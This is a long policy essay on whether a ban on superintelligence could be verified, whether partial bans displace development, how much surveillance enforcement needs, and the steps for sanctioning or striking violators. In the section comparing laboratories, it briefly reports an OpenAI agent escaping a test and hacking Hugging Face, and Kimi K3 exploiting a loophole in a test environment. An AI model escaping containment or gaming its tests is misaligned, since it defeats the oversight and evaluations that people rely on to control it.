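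Nuclear test bans show how negotiators can fit a rule to what they can detect. The 1963 treaty permitted underground tests because they were hard to detect from abroad. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Monitoring has since improved enough that the comprehensive test ban's international network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's tests, including one of less than a kiloton in 2006.

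Like nuclear safeguards, a ban on superintelligence relies on tracking scarce equipment from a few suppliers and large sites that use a lot of power. Chips can carry serial numbers, and inspectors can count them much as they count missiles. But a nuclear test shakes the ground, and enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can collect years later. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable trace outside the building, and the same chips can switch from legal to illegal work without being physically changed. Inspectors must also discover the project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear monitoring network can do its job by detecting a test after it happens.

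The incentives also differ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons and required weaker states to do without. A ban on superintelligence would require the US and China to give up something both might want, as the Biological Weapons Convention required of the superpowers. The nuclear record therefore probably understates the hazard of violation. However, states may have less reason to cheat on a superintelligence ban than on the biological convention, because they can't be as sure of controlling a superintelligence as they could be of controlling anthrax.

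### What changes the hazard over time

Better algorithms are the greatest long-term threat to detection. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in just over two years, 1,000 in just over four, and 16 in eight. A cheat could then train a model as capable as today's best on a cluster too small to need declaring under the MIRI agreement. Superintelligence may need far more computation than today's models did, which would delay the problem by an unknown amount.

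The calculation shows why MIRI's agreement restricts research as well as chips. If a ban on research slowed the gains to 30% a year, the same training run would still need about 10,000 chips after nine years and would take 33 years to fit on 16 chips. But progress may not be steady. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, as much as almost two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery on that scale could make an inspection system obsolete with little warning.

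Chips' performance per watt has also risen by about 60% a year. If both trends continued, in under two years a project that draws 130 megawatts today would draw less than 10 megawatts, the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. A ban could slow the gains in chip efficiency by controlling chip production, and those gains would help a secret project only if it could obtain the newer chips.

Inspectors also have less time to catch a violation as the number of chips grows. In Gan's model, the world's computing power doubles every six months even during a pause. A follower that breaks the agreement at the start needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, but one that breaks it after two years needs only 5.7. Cooperation stops being worth its monitoring cost once this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in the nineteenth month. The inputs are invented, but the mechanism is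 plausible and is a reason to limit chip production. MIRI's draft would let the council set a limit, while a hardwired pause would stop the production of training-capable chips.

AI can shorten a secret project. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that existing models already help researchers build their successors. A ban that starts later would therefore leave the world with better research tools and less work remaining to reach superhuman AI. This is a particular problem for the hardwired pause. Inference-only chips may not be able to train a new model, but the approved models running on them could help people design better training methods for use elsewhere. Researchers would still need training-capable chips to test most of those methods, which would slow them down.

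Other changes would make cheating harder. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose value unless its owner could replace it. Inspectors would gain experience, and chips with built-in monitoring might become available. The hazard could well be high in the first years, while inspectors search for old chips using unfinished tools, then fall, and rise again as training becomes cheaper.

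A good early record could therefore mislead. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for the first five years and doubles every five years after that. The ban has an 86% chance of lasting ten years, which is higher than with a constant 3% hazard, but only a 46% chance of lasting 20. Nearly half of the 20-year risk of failure falls in the last five years. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the ban to build superintelligence themselves. If the hazard rises, they might face that choice long before inspectors have caught anyone.

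## Partial and unilateral bans

Inspectors can't stop a project that is legal where it takes place. If the US outlawed superintelligence and China didn't, or if both outlawed it but exempted their armed forces, some developers could carry on. The main objection to such a partial ban is displacement, meaning that development shifts from the actors it binds to those it doesn't. In the running example, a partial ban raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 25% because of displacement.

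### The displacement argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some developers take much more care than others to keep control of their systems.
2. The careful ones are more likely to support a ban, to work in a country that adopts one and to obey it.
3. When they stop, a careless developer has a better chance of building superintelligence first.
4. The first superintelligence may settle the outcome for everyone, so the care taken by whoever builds it matters more than the industry's average.

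A partial ban could therefore reduce the number of people working on superintelligence and still make a catastrophe more likely.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of an online debate about pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the debate, lists the effects Belrose expected if only some countries paused. Illegal laboratories in those countries would rent computers abroad, the researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign companies, and governments outside the pause would invest in AI to get ahead. Alexander saw the same problem among companies, since those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

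The laboratories now use the argument too. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its new policy, published in February 2026, separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic warns in the policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

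Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Any developer that thinks it is the most careful can use the same reasoning to justify continuing, which is Tan's saviour premium applied to companies.

Development can shift simply because rivals continue their programmes and catch up after the leader stops. It can also shift because projects and staff move abroad, which speeds up the followers. Moving is easiest from a small country. ControlAI's draft bill covers only activity in the UK, so Google DeepMind could move its London researchers to California and continue. The move would do little for safety but also little harm, since the same company would be doing the same work. Researchers can emigrate within months, but moving a site with 100,000 chips would take longer, so American companies would find it harder to leave.

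Military programmes could continue at home if a ban exempted national security. Bostrom expects such an exemption to lead to more destructive uses of AI, less openness, a higher risk of a coup and perhaps less competent work on alignment. AI companies already have close ties to the armed forces. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. When interviewers pressed Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in a deadly strike during the US campaign against Iran, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. An exemption might therefore leave the same country in the lead but with fewer outsiders able to check its work.

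### Where the example's risks come from

The running example divides developers into careful ones, whose superintelligence would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, and careless ones, whose superintelligence would carry a 35% risk. Like the rest of the example, these figures are invented. If f is the chance that a careful developer finishes first, the overall risk is:

f × 15% + (1 − f) × 35%

| Situation | Chance that a careful developer finishes first | Risk of catastrophe |
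|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 20% |
| Partial ban | 50% | 25% |
| Evaded ban | 25% | 30% |
| Careful developers stop entirely | 0% | 35% |

Even if someone violates a ban in secret, a careful developer might still build superhuman AI first. The violator might be careful, or the countries that complied might discover the project in time to restart their own.

The harm from displacement is the fall in the careful developers' chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the two risks. For a partial ban this is 25% of 20 points, or 5 points. If the ban reduced their chance by half as much, the harm would be 2.5 points, and the attempt would lower the risk by 0.5 points instead of leaving it unchanged. If instead the gap between the risks were halved (to 17.5% and 27.5%, say), the harm from both a partial ban and an evaded ban would halve, and the attempt would lower the risk by 0.75 points.

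These figures leave out any benefit from delay. If careful developers stop entirely, the ban helps only if the delay cuts the careless developers' risk from 35% to below 20%. If safety research lowers every developer's risk by a fifth each year, the delay would have to last two and a half years. At a tenth each year, it would have to last more than five. A partial ban that leaves careful developers with an even chance needs less time, because one year at the faster rate brings its 25% risk back down to 20%.

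The careless developers would have to use that research, which is unlikely because the example assumes they are careless. Belrose also expected a pause to slow safety research, because researchers learn more from advanced models and might need official permission for their experiments.

The calculation assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If every developer still builds its own, and the risks are independent, a careful project and a careless one have a combined risk of about 45%, whichever finishes first. Stopping the careful project lowers this to 35%. A supporter of a unilateral ban could therefore argue that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. This argument fails if the first safe superintelligence could protect the world from later, more dangerous ones.

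If the two risks are 95% and 99%, the same shift towards careless developers adds only 1 percentage point to the overall risk. The value of a partial ban then depends almost entirely on how much delay it causes and whether anyone can use that time.

### How much more careful the leaders are

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best available comparison. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026, using the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The last column gives each company's grade for its strategy and research for preventing the worst outcomes.

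| Company | Home country | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in the UK | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two countries' averages. Anthropic would probably join a voluntary pause sooner than xAI would, whereas an American law would stop both. The displacement argument is therefore stronger against voluntary pauses than against national bans.

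The index is also only a rough guide to risk. It rewards companies for publishing information, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba returned the institute's survey. No one knows how many percentage points of catastrophe risk separate a C+ from an F. Even the leaders get a D+ or worse for existential safety, so the example's gap of 20 percentage points may overstate how much safer they are.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies disclose little about their safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results by launch. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all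 three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for the US.

Results from outside tests are more mixed. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores over the previous year. The scores of three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose at first and then fell. A company can evidently improve within months, at least on the behaviour that such tests measure.

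China's government has also begun to act on loss of control. In May 2026 it told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and is now drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* points out that many Chinese safeguards come from the state and don't depend on a company's goodwill. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model in September and a new safety department at ByteDance in October.

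These steps don't yet amount to a plan for superintelligence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, and that regulators still focus on information security and political content. SemiAnalysis found no binding duties that grow stricter as models become more capable.

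The leading American laboratories have had serious lapses too. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a closed test environment, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. The leading American laboratories are probably more careful than the Chinese ones, but the gap is smaller and less stable than the usual version of the displacement argument suggests.

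### How far behind the followers are

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so if the US stopped, the lag alone would provide only a short delay. Any further delay would have to come from slowing the followers.

Suppose American developers are three years from superintelligence and Chinese developers are three and a half. To delay superintelligence by the two and a half years in the earlier calculation, a ban would have to make Chinese developers take five and a half years. Losing American chips and models would have to cut their speed by more than a third.

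That is possible, because the followers depend on the leaders in several ways. If Fithian is right, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. An analysis from Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the US had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. An American ban would slow the country's rivals if it also ended such sales, but continued sales would help them overtake the US. Followers also save effort by imitating the leaders' methods and models, and they would have nothing new to imitate once the leaders stopped. But China is building its own chip industry, and a ban would give it another reason to hurry.

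The size of the lead also limits how long the leader can pause. In Alexander's example, a West two years ahead of China could pause for just under two years and still finish first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no inspectors or new laws and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead among today's developers is only a few months.

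A leader that uses up its whole lead by pausing takes a considerable risk. In the example, suppose the pause reduces the careful developers' chance of finishing first from 75% to 50%, and careless developers carry on as before. The careful developers would have to cut their risk from 15% to 5% during those few months just to keep the overall risk at 20%. A shorter pause that doesn't change who wins helps if it makes their system any safer.

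If the US and China both joined a ban, as MIRI proposes, the followers outside it would be much further behind. They would include Mistral, which came last in the index. The gap in care might then be larger than the one between the US and China, but the delay would also be longer, and the two superpowers would share an interest in keeping others from catching up.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

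A stop by the leader might also change how hard its rivals try. Carl Shulman, co-author of the 2013 racing model, expects the effect to be bad on balance. In the discussion below the essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, which cites his objections to a pause, he explained that a closer race leaves less time for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrive. A pause that later collapsed could therefore do harm even if the careful developers still won. In the example, if a close race raised the careful developers' risk from 15% to 20%, the risk under a partial ban would be 27.5% instead of 25%.

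There are three replies to Shulman. A rival that gained a commanding lead could be more careful, a rival that no longer feared defeat might also pause, and a rival that depended on copying would slow down. Shulman thinks the first two are less likely than a closer race. He accepts that the third is partly true, but expects most of the slowdown to come early, when it matters less. The model by Roussel and colleagues also has a range in which only the leader stops.

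China's first reaction to American talk of restraint was hostile. After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development in September, the state newspaper China Daily described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese developers might "need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worried the Americans. But these were responses to speeches. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the danger as a trick if the US closed its most advanced projects, because that would be a large sacrifice.

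For that reason, the essay *We're not ready* tentatively favours some unilateral bans. Its author, who is married to Anthropic's president, thinks a US law against larger training runs would probably be good even without progress on international enforcement, but has very low confidence in this judgement. The law would need broad public support, and its main benefit would be to send a signal to other countries. The author would oppose a pause by executive order that the next administration was likely to reverse, but calls this view a guess. Still, it makes sense that a rival would take a lasting law more seriously than a temporary order.

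Unilateral restraint can make an agreement easier to reach without making a rival stop, as happened with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. This helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention within three years, but the Soviet Union went on to violate it in secret.

### Displacement in other fields

Economists have measured displacement most thoroughly in climate policy, where they call it carbon leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that binding emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had moved production abroad. Permits were cheap in the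 years studied, and many companies received them free.

These results are only mildly reassuring. A ban on superintelligence would stop a developer's main project rather than take a few percent of its revenue, so the incentive to move would be far stronger. Leakage could also undermine a ban more completely than it undermines a climate policy. A policy that cuts emissions by ten tonnes at home and raises them by two abroad keeps most of its benefit, but if a ban stops ten projects and two continue elsewhere, those two might be enough for a catastrophe.

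Limits on stem-cell research are a closer comparison because they affected scientists directly. In August 2001, President Bush restricted federal funding to work on human embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared the field with other research and estimated that US publications fell 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy. The decline occurred mostly between 2001 and 2003, and researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery. The policy therefore delayed the work for a few years before scientists found ways around it, but it limited only federal funding, and privately funded research remained legal.

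The effect of American chip controls on Chinese AI is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how far Chinese companies would have got without them. Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier despite several years of restrictions, so cutting off chips doesn't quickly remove a determined follower. The controls might also have made the followers less careful. Several people the Asia Society interviewed in China argued that a shortage of computing power leaves laboratories less of it for testing and evaluation. They had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, but a company with too few chips may well cut safety tests first. If so, measures that delay careless developers could also increase the risk they pose.

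### The ban that a campaign gets

Many advocates reply that they have never asked for a unilateral ban. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes talks with China while the opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral ban. The piece quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says it is "primarily asking for an international pause", and Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to act together that no country falls behind by joining. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, then the rest of the world.

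The reply is fair to most of these people, though PauseAI has also said that individual countries should act immediately. The reply answers the charge that they are naive about China, but campaigners don't choose which version of their proposal becomes law. The US Congress or the British Parliament can pass a national ban without China's consent. Even if every campaigner wanted a treaty, public pressure might produce a national law first, and the negotiations that were supposed to follow might fail.

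Advocates could answer that a national ban is a useful first step. In the running example, passing one is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of leading to an effective ban, because the gain from success is three times the harm from a ban that stays partial. If displacement adds only 2 points, the threshold falls to 12%. Shulman similarly warns campaigners against intermediate goals that would make things much worse if the global effort failed but only slightly improve its chance of success.

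The number of countries that join also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares's website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition that included the US, China and Russia. Such a ban would still be partial, but far less development could move to other countries than under a ban by the US alone. Campaigners can also ask for laws that take effect only when rival countries adopt the same rules, so that the careful developers don't have to stop first.

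## The surveillance that enforcement requires

Even if every capable country joins a ban, each government must still enforce it at home and let its rivals check the results. The number of people it must watch depends on what the ban controls. The agreement Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI covers chip factories and large data centres, smaller clusters of chips, and research.

| What the agreement controls | People affected | Main methods |
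|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and large data centres | Staff at a few chip makers and several hundred large sites | Inspectors on site, cameras, power measurements |
| Smaller clusters | Any company, university or person with more than 16 H100s | Compulsory registration, searches for hidden chips |
| Research and publication | At least several thousand AI researchers | Interviews, employment checks, auditors in the workplace |

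### Factories, data centres and smaller clusters

Controlling factories and large data centres intrudes on the fewest people. Under the MIRI agreement, large data centres would stay in private hands, and governments already inspect some private businesses continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present.

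The main threat to privacy at these sites comes from the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows with approval. Developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, which might include medical or bank records. The draft requires logs of who sees what and forbids inspectors from taking data away.

Registering smaller clusters affects more people, because a register is little use unless officials also search for chips that aren't on it. Governments would check sales records, question data centre technicians and send the police after suspected smugglers. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Once the agreement's council approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and foreign officials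 could search anyone who left the site in the meantime. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year.

Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so few would have to register. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the limit should be high enough that ordinary people don't break it. But Scher and colleagues already suggest that it might have to fall to eight.

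### Restrictions on research

The agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, including methods that need much less compute
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but countries would have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

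Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI companies.

The number of people affected depends on which groups officials include. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, and that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most important hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues would concentrate on the smaller groups and prefer to monitor chip companies rather than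 all their employees. But they also worry that a few people could pursue unconventional approaches to AI on ordinary computers, which interviews with the staff of famous laboratories wouldn't uncover.

Some of the monitoring could be fairly gentle. In 1994 an international centre began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, which also kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. AI researchers who lost their jobs to a ban might accept similar help, which would give them less reason to join a secret project.

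The boundaries of restricted research could also change. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could widen them immediately for 30 days. Any member of the executive council could veto keeping the wider boundaries beyond 30 days, whereas in the earlier draft a majority of a 15-member council could approve this. The veto makes it harder to keep widening the rules, but the council would start with only the US and China, so researchers everywhere else would be subject to rules that their governments couldn't block.

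### Why the burden grows

If the computation needed for training keeps falling threefold each year, a run that needs 16 chips today will need only one chip two and a half years from now. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to move from data centres to offices and eventually to homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

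Restricting research, which its proponents admit is normally a bad idea, would delay this. At the slower rate of 30% a year considered earlier, going from 16 chips to one would take more than ten years. Monitoring a few thousand researchers could therefore partly replace monitoring millions of computers.

Better hardware also makes a ban harder to enforce. In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, the writer Matthew Barnett pointed out that the price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, the price would return to its old level within about a decade. The MIRI agreement also restricts chip research to try to prevent this. Barnett also noted that the human brain runs on about 12 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently require a data centre. Nobody knows whether engineers can match the brain's efficiency,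 but a ban meant to last for generations would have to allow for the possibility.

If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask them to do, which is much more intrusive than checking that chips aren't training a new model. Scher and colleagues didn't think the models of August 2025 were obviously that capable. Models have improved a lot since, so a ban that began now might need some of this monitoring from the start.

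### The argument from tyranny

Barnett and Nora Belrose argue that the enforcement system a worldwide ban would need could lead to permanent tyranny. They count this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve. Belrose thinks this risk would make even a successful global pause harmful on balance.

Barnett's version starts from the incentive to cheat. Governments broadly agree they would benefit from a minimum tax on capital, yet tax havens survive because each country gains by undercutting the others. A country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more than any tax haven, so holding every country to a ban for decades would probably take something like a world government. As AI became cheaper to build, that government would have to police individuals and their publications. Barnett calls the likely result a "global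 police state". The damage might also outlast the ban, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

The comparison with tax havens leaves out the fear that a country secretly building superintelligence might destroy itself, a risk that cutting taxes doesn't carry. If governments believed in this danger, they could keep to a ban without a world government, as in the stag hunt discussed earlier. Barnett's argument is stronger if many governments don't believe in it, or if small groups of people could build superintelligence themselves. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 found the evidence for such a catastrophe too abstract to justify risking a police state.

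### Caplan's probabilities

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

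The difference comes from Caplan's account of why totalitarian regimes end. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only because their successors were less committed. Many senior officials lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. A world government would have neither problem because there would be no other countries to compare it with or for it to fall behind.

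By Caplan's reasoning, merging countries is more dangerous than surveillance. He thought better surveillance alone was unlikely to make totalitarian regimes last longer, since they could already control their populations by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He saw secret doubters inside the ruling party as the real threat to these regimes. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes surveillance more seriously and warns that better lie detection could expose such doubters. Caplan wrote in 2008, before AI could read millions of private messages, so his view of surveillance now looks too relaxed.

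80,000 Hours also thinks the overall risk is much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't last forever. The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions, since Caplan's requires a regime to last only a thousand years. The page quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, and calls it a dark age if our prospects survive it.

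Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government. But in a post on Econlib (2008), he admitted that he had never lost a night's sleep over campaigns against asteroids or global warming ending in totalitarianism. Caplan acknowledges in the chapter that his probabilities are guesses. They are mainly useful for showing which changes would make tyranny more likely.

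### What universal monitoring would cost

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would need extremely effective policing to survive. He describes one possible surveillance system, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour, and the officers can send a drone or the police.

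Bostrom calculated that a system costing about $140 per person each year could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a threshold for affordability, and Bostrom doesn't show that anyone could build the system for that amount. He reasons that universal monitoring could become affordable because cameras, data transmission and storage keep getting cheaper and AI would do most of the watching. He adds that savings from reducing ordinary crime might cover the cost.

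The expense of universal surveillance is therefore unlikely to prevent it for long. Bostrom recognises that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try a better alternative. The tags would catch individuals, but the most likely violators in a ban's early years are governments with secret projects. The tags would do little to stop them because each government would run the monitoring in its own country.

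### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of a ban can answer that monitoring a few hundred sites is very different from monitoring a population. They are right about the early years, when even interviewing everyone who attends the main AI conferences would reach fewer than one person in 100,000. But this answer holds only while building superintelligence takes a large project. Barnett was objecting to a ban without an end date, and supporters of such a ban would have to show that research restrictions could indefinitely keep superintelligence expensive to build.

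Nuclear safeguards are good evidence that an inspection agency can stay within its remit. Inspectors have monitored nuclear sites around the world for decades without becoming a world government, and the number of independent countries has grown. This record can't rule out a small risk, though, because a system with a 2% chance of leading to tyranny would still turn out well 98% of the time. The comparison is also limited because nuclear inspectors look mainly for rare materials, and their agency has no power to stop physicists from publishing.

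National powers over dangerous technology have sometimes widened. American arms-export rules exist to control military and some dual-use technology, but the government listed cryptography as a defence article and used the rules until 1996 to restrict its private development and use, although banks and software companies needed it. A ban on superhuman AI could similarly widen, without any change in the law, as ordinary computers became powerful enough to cross its limits.

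The cryptography case is also mildly reassuring because the restrictions eventually ended, but they ended in a country with elections, independent courts and companies that wanted to sell encryption. A worldwide ban would apply to people who have none of these protections, and its members could not look to a country outside it to see what they were missing. We can't infer from one case how often narrow powers spread, but it is a good reason to give any ban an expiry date and require a new vote for every extension.

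Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than a ban would. They think that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it, with little public oversight. If it obeyed them, they could gain unrivalled economic and military power. A ban would give other people time to build institutions that could restrain whoever controls superintelligence.

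This is the strongest of the replies because it concerns what would happen without a ban. But its strength depends on how large a lead the winner would have. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping an AI breakthrough to themselves long enough to dominate the world. The short lead of today's best models offers some support for this, though a self-improving AI might extend it. A temporary ban would also only postpone the problem unless governments used the time to spread control of AI more widely.

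### The cost in the example

Suppose an effective ban adds a 2-point risk of lasting tyranny, which we count as equally bad as catastrophe. An effective ban then lowers the overall risk by 13 points instead of 15, and its contribution to the expected value falls from 1.5 points to 1.3. The attempt now raises the overall risk by 0.2 points, and the break-even chance of an effective ban rises from 10% to about 11%. The change matters little if the baseline risk is 95%, because an effective ban would still lower the risk by 63 points.

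Caplan puts the chance of a lasting tyranny at 25% under a single world government and at almost zero in a world of separate countries. By these estimates, to add those 2 points of risk, the ban would have to make a world government about 8 percentage points more likely. That seems high for an agreement that leaves countries independent and mostly inspects computers, but less so for a ban that lasts for centuries and has to be enforced inside every home.

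The risk builds up the longer the ban lasts. A risk of two percentage points over 20 years is about 0.1% a year. At that rate, it would cancel the 15-point gain from a permanent ban after about 160 years.

Superintelligence could also lead to tyranny if it isn't banned, and counting that risk could favor the attempt again. If the baseline includes a 3-point risk that whoever controls superintelligence becomes a permanent tyrant, an effective ban would remove it. The ban's gain would then be 16 points after subtracting the 2 points for surveillance. With the same 3 points added to the other outcomes, the attempt lowers the overall risk by 0.1 points.

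Less surveillance would reduce the danger of tyranny but make cheating easier. Suppose the 2 points come entirely from the research restrictions, and apply whenever every capable country has joined, whether or not somebody cheats. The restrictions then add 0.3 points of risk overall, since every capable country joins in 15% of cases. They lower the risk by 0.25 points for each percentage point of probability they shift from an evaded ban to an effective one. They would therefore offset the risk they add if they cut the share of these bans that somebody evades from a third to about a quarter.

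## Sanctions, sabotage and military force

Inspectors can't shut down a secret project they expose. If a state cheats on a ban, or stays outside it and keeps developing superintelligence, the members have to make that state stop. They can pressure it with sanctions, or use sabotage or military force to destroy what it has built.

### The steps of enforcement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI has the most detailed plan for this. It runs roughly from the mildest measure to the most violent:

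1. **Denial of chips.** Members stop selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, and pursue smugglers.
2. **Questions and inspections.** A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The agreement's council can then order an inspection, closer monitoring or the surrender of chips.
3. **Sanctions.** Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
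4. **Sabotage and seizure.** Members hack the project or seize its chips.
5. **Strikes.** Members destroy the hardware by military force.

The draft by Scher and colleagues calls the last two steps "Protective Actions" and would allow them where there is "credible evidence" that a state is building superintelligence or is about to. They must be "necessary and proportionate" and must come after the milder steps, except in emergencies. A single member can decide to act, and the council reviews the decision afterwards. The attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and must not annex territory or use the attack to change a regime. The commentary says that even narrow airstrikes "should always be treated as a last resort". According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, enforcement could lead to "even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

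Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that follows these rules. But the promise doesn't bind states that haven't signed the treaty, and they are likely targets. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others may still attack it if it then tries to build superintelligence. The draft justifies Protective Actions under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 51 permits a strike against a danger that is still developing.

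Milder steps can be blocked or take too long. The US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, so an appeal to the council is useless against any of them. The council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, but Iran accepted firm limits on its nuclear programme only in 2015. A secret AI project that needed three years would have finished well within that time.

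Slow measures would work better if a violator had to start from nothing. Scher and colleagues think that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft lets countries keep the chips so that people can still use existing AI. Enforcement would therefore have to rely more on measures that work within months.

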